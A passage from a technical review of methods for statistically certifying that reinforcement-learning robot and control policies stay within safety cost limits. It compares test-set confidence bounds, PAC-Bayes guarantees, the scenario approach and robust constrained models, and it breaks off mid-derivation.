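| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 61.6% | 45.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

These tests bear most directly on new environments, and their cost results are fairly encouraging. The unconstrained policies exceeded a cost of 100 in most episodes, while the constrained ones rarely did but left many more tasks unfinished. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 100 less often on the mild layouts than on the usual ones, but it failed to finish 62% of its tasks. A tester who looked only at cost would have missed this and concluded that it generalised perfectly. No policy passed on either kind of changed layout. The study gives no mean costs for these tests, so it is unclear how far the means moved from 25.

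Sensor noise harmed performance far more than anything else tested. Gaussian noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range raised the TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate from 4.6% to 74%. Its mean reward fell from 23.4 to −0.8, and its mean cost rose from 28.9 to 37.0. Under the same noise, the ant failed its task in 92% of episodes, and its reward dropped from 2,863 to −52. Its mean cost fell from 29.7 to 2.6, well below the training limit, because it was hardly running and so kept to the speed limit.

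Changes in the physics had little effect on the TRPO-Lagrangian car. Scaling its mass and floor friction by up to 25% in either direction, much smaller changes than Kwon and colleagues made in their robot experiments, left its failure rate between 4.6% and 5.3%. The policy failed the test at all nine combinations of mass and friction, including the unchanged one, but its failure rate was already so close to the threshold with unchanged physics that these failures are little evidence of how physics changes affect safety.

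Delays of up to five time steps between decision and action made the car slightly safer but lowered its reward, which fell from 23.4 to 18.6 at five steps. The failure rate at that delay was 4.2%. In the table from GS and colleagues, this policy passes in seven of the nine settings with a delay and fails in all three without one, although they write that it is unreliable under delay.

### Bounds on mean cost for 75 policies

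Haroon and Fleming tested policies trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the actions in recorded episodes. Their method trains the network only on episodes that look safe. They use 200 labelled recordings to try to certify that at most 25% of these chosen episodes exceed the cost limit. The certificate covers only the chosen episodes, so a policy trained on them can still exceed the limit. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the chosen episodes were over the limit of 20, but the policies trained on them had a mean cost of 58.9.

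They therefore tested the policies themselves separately, using five training seeds for each of 15 tasks and running each of the 75 policies for 2,000 new episodes. They bounded each policy's mean cost with the empirical Bernstein inequality at 90% confidence, taking 1,000 as the largest possible cost. A task counts as certified only if the bounds for all five policies are within the limit.

| Task | Mean cost | Highest of five upper bounds | Limit | Certified |
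|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.3 | 12.2 | 20 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 1.1 | 8.4 | 20 | Yes |
| Ant | 1.5 | 5.8 | 20 | Yes |
| Hopper | 3.9 | 13.1 | 20 | Yes |
| Swimmer | 59.7 | 221.3 | 20 | No |
| CarGoal1 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25 | Yes |
| CarGoal2 | 17.3 | 24.1 | 25 | Yes |
| PointGoal1 | 9.4 | 16.2 | 25 | Yes |
| PointGoal2 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 25 | Yes |
| PointButton1 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 25 | Yes |
| PointButton2 | 28.9 | 39.4 | 25 | No |
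| CarButton1 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 25 | Yes |
| CarButton2 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 25 | No |
| PointCircle1 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 25 | No |
| PointCircle2 | 89.0 | 130.8 | 25 | No |

Ten tasks are certified, although the average cost over the five policies is within the limit on twelve. An earlier round with 100 episodes per policy put the same twelve averages within the limit, but it couldn't have certified any of them. The part of the bound that allows for unseen large costs is about 71 on its own after 100 episodes, compared with 3.5 after 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality would have added 24 to every mean even with 2,000 episodes, and no task would have passed.

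In CarButton2, all five policies have measured mean costs within the limit of 25, but the highest upper confidence bound is 26.1, so the test does not confirm that all five meet the limit. With 4,000 episodes, that bound would have fallen below 25 if the measured means and spread had stayed the same.

Each of the 75 bounds has its own 10% chance of error, and Haroon and Fleming make no joint claim about them. These individual bounds suit a buyer who chose one policy in advance. Someone who wanted 90% confidence that all 75 hold at once would need a Bonferroni correction, which adds at least 5 to every bound. CarGoal2, PointGoal2, PointButton1 and CarButton1 would then lose their certificates.

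### Five training seeds on PointCircle1

On PointCircle1, a robot earns reward for circling and incurs cost for leaving a permitted area. The five policies tested there came from the same method, but three had mean costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had means of 27.6 and 59.1. The average over all five is 21.0, within the limit of 25, so a paper that reported only this average would list the method as safe on the task, even though two of the five policies have mean costs above the limit.

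The two bad policies also fail in different ways. The one with a mean of 59.1 has a median episode cost of 54, so it exceeds the limit in most episodes. The other has a median of 14, but a minority of high-cost episodes raises its mean above the limit. A short test would probably detect the first policy's failure but could easily miss the second's.

Haroon and Fleming looked for measures that could identify bad policies before running them. Across all 75 policies, they compared mean cost with the number of recordings selected, the share of recordings kept and the share of unsafe episodes among them. The correlations were between 0.30 and 0.36, so each measure explains only about a tenth of the variation in mean cost. In practice, they could find the bad policies only by running them. A certificate for one policy therefore can't cover another from the same algorithm, even when the two differ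 only in their training seed.

### Mean cost and the share of expensive episodes

The same policies look much worse by the kind of measure that GS and colleagues use. Haroon and Fleming pooled the 100-episode tests over all 15 tasks and calculated an upper bound on the share of episodes that went over the cost limit. The bound was 22.4% for their own method, 62.7% for policies that copied every recording, and 24.3% for policies that copied only recordings known to be within the limit. With 7,500 pooled episodes, the last bound is within about a percentage point of the measured share, so roughly a quarter of those policies' episodes went over the limit even though no episode in their training data did. Copying is imperfect, and many of the copied episodes were only just within the limit.

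On PointGoal2, all five policies trained with the method are certified on mean cost, but the upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit is 31.8%. If that bound had to be 5% or lower, only three tasks (Walker2d, Ant and Hopper) would pass instead of ten. Even those three passes would apply to a policy picked at random from the five, not necessarily to each one, because the bound pools their episodes.

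The table compares TRPO-Lagrangian's policies with the cloned policies on the three tasks that appear in both studies. On the ant task, the cloned policies had a cost limit of 20 instead of 25.

| | Mean cost | Upper bound on the mean | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 29.3 | 44.3 | 21.7 |
| PointGoal1, cloned | 9.4 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| CarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 28.9 | 43.9 | 23.4 |
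| CarGoal1, cloned | 8.1 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 29.7 | 44.7 | 2,863 |
| Ant, cloned | 1.5 | 5.8 | 2,499 |

The cloned policies keep their costs well below the limits. They earn only about a third of the reward on the two goal tasks, but 87% of it on the ant task. Lagrangian training steers cost towards the limit, which leaves no room for the margin that any confidence bound adds. Even a perfectly trained policy with a true mean cost of 25 would almost never be certified for a limit of 25. A designer who wants a certificate has to train to a lower limit and accept less reward.

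The two studies certify different claims about similar distributions. A pass from GS and colleagues means that at most 5% of episodes fail, with a cost limit of 100, in the task's usual layouts or under one specified disturbance. Their correction covers the combinations they tested, and performance between those combinations remains an assumption. The certificates from Haroon and Fleming cover mean cost at the original limit, averaged over whatever the task's simulator redraws between episodes. On the five running and swimming tasks, the simulator redraws little more than the starting pose, so those results apply to practically a single environment. Neither group ran repeated episodes in the same layout, so they can't tell how many layouts have a mean cost above the limit.

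### Other certificates from 2025 and 2026

The method of Schnitzer and colleagues bounds the share of environments in which a policy falls short. They demonstrate it on a row of cells that a robot must cross in five steps. Each environment has its own probability $p$ that the robot slips at a given step, so the robot succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. They sample 250 environments, run 1,000 episodes in each and calculate a bound at 99% confidence. They chose the distribution of $p$ themselves, so they can compare the bound with the true share. The bound is correct and close to the true value. Even if all 250 environments passed, the upper bound on the share of failing environments would still be about 1.8%.

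The method treats performance as something to maximise, but for episodes of fixed length it accepts any score computed from the episode. If the score were the negative of episode cost and the required level were −25, the method would certify the share of environments that meet a cost limit of 25. A test on the scale of the paper's example would require a quarter of a million episodes.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, certify factory-control policies in simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. They require the operator to specify the distribution of conditions the policy must handle, which they call a deployment contract. Their contract has 70% normal conditions and 30% stressful ones, with sensor noise, delays and drift. They count a policy as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of conditions drawn from the contract. A policy fails if it scores low on a weighted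 mix of violations, worst-case behaviour and recovery time, so the certificate doesn't correspond to a cost limit.

Their method has three steps:

1. It searches for conditions near the boundary between success and failure, using about 152 simulated runs per policy.
2. A neural network predicts the policy's failure rate from the results, and the method adds a safety margin based on the network's errors for 500 other policies.
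3. The policy goes into service if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5%. If the prediction alone is above 5%, the method rejects the policy. In between, it abstains and a conventional controller takes over.

In the experiments, 4.4% of the policies that the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and it reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. The method is proven to keep the chance that a policy drawn at random from a population is both unsafe and approved to at most 10%. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because approving every policy would satisfy it if only 8% of trained policies were unsafe. An operator would learn more about a particular policy by running it in conditions drawn directly from the contract. As few as 59 such conditions, with no failures, would bound that policy's failure rate at 5%.

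Some researchers instead try to bound a new policy's probability of a safety violation before running it. *SPoRt* (2025) starts from an existing policy with a known bound and limits how far the new policy may depart from it. In the simplest version of this argument, the new policy makes no action more than $r$ times as likely as the old one does, so a violation within an episode of $T$ steps is at most $r^T$ times as likely as before. With $r = 1.01$, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps but about 21,000 for 1,000 steps, so a useful bound on long episodes requires the new policy to stay extremely close to the old one. The argument also assumes that both policies run in the same environments.

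*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a trained policy violates its safety constraints. The bounds come from barrier certificates, which are functions fitted to sampled scenarios to mark out a region of states where the policy behaves safely. A wide gap between the bounds means little is known about the policy's safety, so the method generates more states from the region where the bounds disagree. Like *SPoRt*, it bounds the probability of a violation rather than the mean cost.

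## Guarantees computed from the training environments

A policy can't train on environments held out for testing. This hardly matters when a scenario generator can produce more, but a team with scans of 60 buildings loses one for training each time it holds one out. A policy's cost in its training environments may be low only because it has fitted them, so that cost can't be used uncorrected as a test result. Some methods correct for this fit and calculate a guarantee from the training environments. Others build a test into the training algorithm or train against every model in a stated set.

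### A safety test inside the training algorithm

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, present algorithms that aim to generalise safely from a set of accessible environments to new ones from the same distribution. An algorithm of this type has four steps:

1. It sets some of the accessible environments aside.
2. It trains a candidate policy on the rest.
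3. It runs a safety test in the environments it set aside, such as checking whether a confidence bound on the cost is within the limit.
4. It returns the policy if the test succeeds, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

For a limit on average cost, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the algorithm returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } \bar{J}_C(\pi) > d\bigr] \le \delta.$$

The statistics are the same as for a separate test set, but the designer commits to the test before training starts. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also satisfy the guarantee, so a user needs to know how often an algorithm returns a policy. Training also has to target a cost below the limit to leave room for the margin that the confidence bound adds.

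According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the analysis by Kostas and colleagues assumes that the policy's performance in each environment is known exactly. This assumption matters for claims about the share of environments in which a policy exceeds the cost limit. Suppose that in every environment, a policy has a cost of 0 in 97% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 3%. Its mean cost is 30, so it exceeds the limit of 25 in every environment. A tester who runs one episode in each of 59 environments, and treats each result as that environment's mean, will find all 59 within the limit about 17% of the time, although the test should pass such a policy at most 5% of the time.

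The guarantee also requires the training environments to be drawn independently. A company that scans ten floors in each of six office towers has 60 layouts, but floors in the same tower are probably so alike that the sample is closer to six independent environments than to 60.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") uses the same environments for training and for the guarantee. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied these bounds to robots. The designer chooses a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies, before seeing any of the environments. Training on $N$ environments then shifts probability towards policies that do well, which gives a new distribution $P$. The robot draws its policy at random from $P$.

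If costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average cost over new environments and over policies drawn from $P$ satisfies

$$\bar{J}_C(P) \;\le\; \hat{J}_C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat{J}_C(P)$ is the average cost in the training environments. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. It acts as a charge for searching, because a designer who considers many policies is more likely to find one that does well by luck. If the prior gives 50 policies equal probability and training settles on one of them, the charge is $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$.

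With $N = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{10 + 8.75}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.097$$

to the training cost. For episodes of 1,000 steps that cost at most 1 each, this is 97 steps, nearly four times a limit of 25. Getting the added term down to 5 steps would take about 436,000 training environments, even if the KL divergence stayed at 10.

Majumdar and colleagues use this formula to train the policy but calculate their final guarantees from a tighter version. It takes the largest $q$ for which

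$$\hat{J}_C \ln\frac{\hat{J}_C}{q} + (1-\hat{J}_C)\ln\frac{1-\hat{J}_C}{1-q} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{N}.$$

The table applies both versions to the same example, on the 1,000-step scale.

| Average training cost | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 19 |
| 1.8 | 99 | 25 |
| 25 | 122 | 68 |
| 50 | 147 | 104 |

The tighter bound can therefore certify a limit of 25 only if the average training cost is about 1.8 or less. A policy that the Lagrangian method has brought to a training cost of 25 gets a bound of 68. The bounds are more useful for failure rates. If a failed episode counts as 1 and any other episode as 0, the last row means that a 5% failure rate in training guarantees a rate of at most 10.4% in new environments.

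The KL divergence can be very large for large neural networks. Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and training moves 10,000 weights by 0.1 each without changing their spread. Each weight then contributes 0.5 to the KL divergence, for a total of 5,000. With 1,000 environments, the simple bound adds 1.58, which is more than the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing about the cost in new environments.

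The guarantee also applies to the average over policies drawn at random from $P$, not to a single fixed policy. If 5% of the policies in $P$ always fail and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 5%. A company that draws one policy and installs it in every robot then has a 5% chance that the whole fleet always fails. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may call for a fixed policy, and they leave extending the guarantee to that case for future work.

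### Guaranteed and measured failure rates

In their main experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot moving at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylinders. The policies convert 20 distance readings into a turning command, and an episode fails if the robot hits something. They also trained an arm to grasp objects and flew a small drone around obstacles in a netted area. All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

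| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 50 possible policies | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Wheeled robot, 10 adjustable numbers | 100 | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| Grasping arm, neural network | 2,000 objects | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Drone, 100 possible policies | 1,000, simulated | 11.4% | 10% (2 of 20 real flights) |

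Every measured rate is below its guarantee. In the first row, the correction for fit allowed for a generalisation gap of about 4 percentage points. The formula gives a guarantee of 17.8% from 100 environments only if the failure rate in training was below 5%, and the robot failed 8.7% of the time in new environments.

With more environments, the PAC-Bayes guarantee has only a small advantage over a separate test set. A designer with 1,000 environments could choose a policy using 500 and test it on the other 500. If the policy failed in 44 of those (8.8%), the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate would be about 12% at 99% confidence, much the same as the PAC-Bayes guarantee. The test would also certify a single frozen policy and work for a network of any size.

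The drone flights don't confirm a failure rate below 11.4%, because with two failures in 20 flights, the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The guarantee applies to new environments from the simulator, and it extends to real flights only if the simulator matches them. The drone had no sensor for obstacles, so a motion-tracking system supplied it with simulated distance readings.

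In the grasping task, the KL term also improved the policy. The network trained to minimise the bound succeeded on 82% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 78% for one trained to minimise only its training cost.

Hsu and colleagues later used PAC-Bayes bounds in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a 2022 method that combines them with a shield for robots navigating indoors.

### Guarantees under a changed distribution

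Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to test environments from a distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ that differs from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, provided that $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}' \,\|\, \mathcal{D}) \le B$ for a known $B$. They trained the wheeled robot among smaller obstacles and tested it among obstacles with an average radius 11 cm greater, which gave $B = 0.0819$. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed failure rate was 19.7% and the measured rate was 8.2%. Training on the larger obstacles gave a guaranteed rate of 11.0% and a measured rate of 7.9%. Training on the smaller obstacles therefore hardly changed the measured failure rate but nearly doubled the guaranteed one.

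Even this modest shift can break a limit on mean cost. If the average cost under $\mathcal{D}$ is 10 out of a possible 1,000, a shift with $B = 0.0819$ could raise it to about 72 by making rare environments with very high costs more common.

Majumdar and colleagues could calculate $B$ because they had written both generators. A team with 60 scanned buildings has no generator for the buildings where its robot will work, so it can't calculate $B$. If $\mathcal{D}'$ includes a kind of building that never occurs under $\mathcal{D}$, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

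### The scenario approach

The scenario approach comes from research on optimisation under uncertainty, where Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved its central theorem in 2008. A designer draws $N$ random scenarios and finds the best solution that satisfies a constraint in all of them. The theorem bounds the probability that this solution violates the constraint in a new scenario. If the problem is convex and has $v$ adjustable numbers, the bound $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ solves

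$$\sum_{i=0}^{v-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

For 1,000 scenarios and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.5% with one adjustable parameter, 1.9% with ten and 12% with a hundred. It grows with the number of adjustable parameters, much as a PAC-Bayes bound grows with the KL divergence.

In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Neural network weights don't have this property. If one network passes a hazard on the left and another passes it on the right, a network with the average of their weights may drive into it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary policy training.

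Researchers have adapted the approach to Markov models whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as the wind. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, find policies with a guarantee for a newly sampled set of parameters. Their method needs complete knowledge of every sampled model. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, remove that requirement, but they hold back half of the models:

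1. They sample 600 models and train a policy on 300 of them.
2. In each of the other 300, they simulate up to a million episodes and calculate a confidence interval for every unknown transition probability.
3. They find the policy's worst possible performance given those intervals.
4. They take the lowest of the 300 results as the performance level they can promise.

The policy is frozen before testing, so only the guaranteed level can be adjusted. If each model were known exactly, the policy's result in a new model would fall below that level with probability at most 1.5%, at 99% confidence. The actual bound is 2.7%, because the models are known only through intervals, some of which could be wrong.

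In one of the six benchmarks, a drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles in changing weather. The policy's guaranteed success rate was 71%. In tests on 1,000 new models, its success rate was below 71% in only 0.3% of them. Across all six benchmarks, this share ranged from 0.2% to 0.5%. This is about as expected, because a new model has a 1 in 301 chance of being worse than all 300 others from the same distribution. About half of the difference between 0.3% and 2.7% comes from requiring 99% confidence, and the other half comes from allowing for intervals that could be wrong.

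They can also guarantee a better level by ignoring the worst results, but more models then fall below that level. Ignoring the ten worst of 300 results raised the bound on the share of models below it to 7.5%, and the measured share to between 2.6% and 5.7%.

The same method works for costs, with the highest cost in place of the lowest performance. But the data determine which cost limit the guarantee covers, and it may not be the one the designer wanted. If the highest cost bound among 300 buildings is 60, the guarantee is that at most 2.7% of new buildings have a mean cost above 60. To get a guarantee for a limit of 25, the designer has to ignore every building with a bound above 25, and each one ignored reduces the share of new buildings guaranteed to meet the limit.

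The basic version also assumes that all the models have the same states and the same possible transitions, although the probabilities may differ. On a wet floor, a robot might slide into positions it could never reach from the same spot on a dry floor, and the intervals would then be wrong for the wet-floor model. Bounds calculated directly from episode costs don't need this assumption.

### Cost limits for every model in a set

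Robust constrained decision processes need no probability distribution over environments. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, P) \le d.$$

The limit then holds regardless of how often each model occurs, if the real environment is in the set. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) studies sets built around a simulator. For every state, action and time step, the set contains all distributions over next states within a distance $\rho$ of the simulator's distribution.

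These sets let the physics change from one step to the next, so they include worlds where the floor is slippery only when the robot is near a hazard. This is more pessimistic than assuming that friction is unknown but constant. Researchers accept the pessimism because finding the best policy is NP-hard without some such independence between states, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in general.

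The choice of distance also affects which models the set includes. With total variation distance, a model in the set can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to any state, even one the robot could not physically reach in a single step. If $\rho = 0.01$, the set includes a model where the robot jumps into the middle of a hazard about ten times in 1,000 steps. If it takes five steps to get out each time, the cost is about 50, and no policy can meet a limit of 25. Two other distances that Ganguly and Ghosh consider, chi-squared and KL, allow only next states that are possible in the simulator.

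Protecting against the worst model also reduces reward, and reduces it more than necessary when the policy has no memory. This example is equivalent to one in a proof by Ganguly and Ghosh. A robot first takes, at random, either a shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a detour, with a reward and cost of 0. It then chooses between another shortcut and another detour with the same rewards and costs. The cost limit is 1, and the probability of starting on the shortcut is somewhere between 40% and 60%.

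A robot that remembers its first route can always take the opposite one next, so its cost and reward are both 1. A robot without memory has to take the second shortcut with a fixed probability $p$. In the worst case for cost, it starts on the shortcut 60% of the time, so $0.6 + p \le 1$ and $p$ is at most 0.4. In the worst case for reward, it starts there 40% of the time and earns at most $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. Ganguly and Ghosh avoid this loss by giving the policy a running count of its remaining allowance. They note that earlier work on robust constrained problems considered only policies without this information.

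Training is also harder than for a single model. The Lagrangian method relies on the constrained problem and its version with a multiplier having the same solution, and this equivalence can fail in the robust problem. Ganguly and Ghosh instead work backwards from the last step of the episode and solve a small optimisation problem at each step. With high probability, the resulting policy's worst-case cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, and its worst-case reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of simulator queries grows as

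$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the episode length. For a grid with 100 positions, 4 moves and episodes of 50 steps, this expression is 125 billion when $\epsilon = 1$. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state on request.

These sets cover changes in how the robot moves, but the cost function stays fixed. If someone moves a hazard, the new floor isn't in the set, however large $\rho$ is. The designer could include the hazard positions in the state, but the number of states would then grow with the number of possible arrangements.

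### From a simplified simulator to the full system

A guarantee can also cover one specific change of environment. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) train a policy for a quadrotor drone in a simplified model where the drone instantly reaches any tilt the policy commands. In the full system, a low-level controller takes time to bring the drone to that tilt.

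They give each step outside a safe region a cost of 1 and train with a limit of $\delta$ on the expected total, so the chance of ever leaving the region in the simplified model is at most $\delta$. In the full system, they prove that

$$\Pr[\text{safe until time } T] \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial error in the tilt, $\alpha$ is the share of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is how much a change in the requested tilt adds to that error. $D$ bounds the total expected change in the requested tilt over the flight, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's motion. On a quadrotor navigation task, Rabiei and colleagues found that safety after the transfer depended on how well the low-level controller tracked the requested tilt.

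The bound weakens as flights get longer. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$, $L = 0.1$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $e_0 = 0$. If the requested tilt changes by a total of 0.5, the drone stays safe with at least 90% probability. If it changes by 0.01 in each of 1,000 steps, the total is 10 and the bound falls below zero. A gust the controller can't counteract would also break the guarantee, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would no longer describe the drone. The bound doesn't cover new obstacles either, since it assumes the safe region is the same in both systems.

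## Whether one fixed environment can certify a cost limit

Some teams have only one environment to test in, such as a single building or test track, but can run a policy there as often as they like. They might hope that enough episodes will make up for the missing environments. The argument that this can't work has three premises:

1. Episodes in an environment $z_0$ estimate the expected cost there, $J_C(\pi, z_0)$, and not the cost anywhere else.
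2. The designer wants a claim about other environments.
3. Nobody has established a link between the cost in $z_0$ and the cost in the others.

If all three premises hold, no number of episodes in $z_0$ can certify the cost limit for new environments. In some cases, there are good reasons to reject one of them.

The second premise describes the usual aim of research on generalisation. In Ni and Kamgarpour's framework, for instance, an agent trains in simulation and then faces a real-world decision process that is new, unknown and drawn from a distribution.

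### Two families that share one floor

Suppose a robot drives towards its goal and brakes when it detects a hazard. On the tested floor, friction is 0.8 and the robot usually stops in time, so its mean cost is 10. That floor could belong to either of two families:

- In family A, every other floor also has a friction of 0.8, and the robot's mean cost is 10 everywhere.
- In family B, every other floor has a friction of 0.2. The robot slides into hazards, and its mean cost is 400 on all of them.

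Episodes on the tested floor have the same probability distribution in families A and B, so any test that uses only those episodes passes the policy equally often in both. If it passes the policy 95% of the time in family A, it does the same in family B, where the policy breaks the limit of 25 on every other floor. More episodes would only give a more precise estimate of the policy's cost on the tested floor, which is 10. Family B is an extreme case, but the diabetes policies of Kwon and colleagues, trained on one patient per cohort, also did much worse on other patients.

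A tester who draws the floor at random learns slightly more than one who picks it by hand. If a share $\phi$ of floors fail, a random floor passes with probability $1-\phi$. The 95% upper bound on $\phi$ is the value at which a pass has a probability of only 5%:

$$1 - \phi = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \phi = 95\%.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for one trial without a failure. It assumes that the tester knows the floor's mean cost exactly, so more episodes on that floor can't lower it. A tester who wrongly counted 10,000 episodes on one floor as 10,000 floors would calculate a bound of 0.03%.

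The average cost across floors is almost as uncertain. If 5% of floors have a mean cost of 10 and the rest have a mean cost of 1,000, the average is about 950, but a randomly drawn floor will have a mean cost of 10 one time in 20.

The same mistake is possible with real robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 successes in 20 independent trials give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, using a two-sided 95% interval. It also warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. In the extreme case where the setup alone determines the outcome, 20 trials with one setup count as one trial, and the lower bound falls to 2.5%.

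Theorems about training also depend on how environments are related. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, in the worst case, efficient generalisation requires strong assumptions about how similar the environments are. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) proves that learning to do well in every environment can be intractable even if all of them have very similar transitions and rewards and share an optimal policy. A stricter similarity condition makes it tractable. These results concern finding a good policy, which may be harder than certifying an existing one, but the two families of floors show that certification also needs a link between environments.

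### A fixed machine in a fixed cell

The second premise is false if the policy will only be used in the environment where it was tested. A welding arm bolted to the floor of a fenced cell may do the same job for years, and its owner doesn't need to know how it would perform in other cells. Testing in that one cell is then the right method, and the variance between environments doesn't matter. With the spread of costs in the earlier example, about 2,400 episodes would bound the mean cost to within 5.

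To support this objection, the owner needs evidence that conditions in use match those in the test. Conditions can change as grease ages, suppliers alter parts and dust settles on cameras. The owner can record joint friction, part weights and light levels over several months and check whether the test covered the same range. Small differences can matter, as they did when GS and colleagues tested the ant policy with slightly disturbed sensor readings.

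Software is also part of the system. *Physical AI* points out that changing the control rate, or how many past observations a policy receives, alters the system the tester evaluated. A simulation of the cell is also a different environment from the cell itself, so applying simulation results to the cell requires a separate argument that the two are close enough.

### Testing the hardest environment

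The third premise fails if the tested environment is provably the hardest. If an environment $z^*$ in a set $Z$ satisfies

$$J_C(\pi, z) \le J_C(\pi, z^*) \quad \text{for all } z \in Z,$$

then showing that the policy meets the limit in $z^*$ certifies it for every environment in the set. No random sample can do that unless it includes them all.

Braking is a simple example. A robot travelling at speed $v$ on a floor with friction $\mu$ needs about $v^2/(2\mu g)$ of distance to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, this is 0.25 metres when friction is 0.8 and 1.02 metres when it is 0.2. If the robot always approaches hazards at that speed and starts braking 1.2 metres away, then a robot that stops in time at a friction of 0.2 will also stop in time on any floor with better grip. Extending the result from that one floor to deployment requires a proof that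 this policy's cost can't rise as friction increases, and measurements showing that no floor in deployment has a friction below 0.2.

Such a proof is harder when the policy reacts to its surroundings. A robot that chooses its own speed might drive faster on a floor with good grip and enter more hazards. In the tests by GS and colleagues, unconstrained car policies had high costs more often on "mild" layouts than on "hard" ones, so a tester can't find the highest-cost environment just by picking the one that looks hardest.

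Measurements can suggest which environment is hardest. Rabiei and colleagues tested their drone policy with low-level controllers of varying speed and damping, using 100 starting conditions for each combination. Safety violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6). This suggests that the slowest, least damped controller is the hardest case, but doesn't prove it. Even where no violations occurred, 100 independent runs would only bound the failure rate at about 3%.

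For small models, a program can calculate a policy's worst performance across a range of environments. Schnitzer and colleagues do this within their intervals for the transition probabilities, in models with up to about 81,000 states. The result covers every environment whose probabilities lie within the intervals, so applying it to deployment requires evidence that the deployment environments' probabilities lie there too. The result can be too pessimistic because the algorithm picks the worst value for each transition separately, and there may be no real environment with all of those values at once.

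### How close environments have to be

A more common reply to the third premise is that the new environments are close to the tested one, so the cost can't change much. Kearns and Singh's 2002 simulation lemma makes this precise.

Suppose two environments differ only in their transition probabilities. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1 that depends on the current state and action. For every state and action, the two distributions over next states are at most $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation, meaning that the probability of reaching any set of next states differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The same frozen policy runs in both environments for $T$ steps.

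1. Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between the robot's state distributions in the two environments at step $t$. The starting distributions are the same, so $\delta_0 = 0$.
2. Running the same transitions can't increase an existing difference, and the difference in transitions adds at most $\varepsilon$. So $\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + \varepsilon$, and therefore $\delta_t \le t\varepsilon$.
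3. Because a step costs between 0 and 1, the expected costs at step $t$ differ by at most $\delta_t$.
4. Adding up the steps gives

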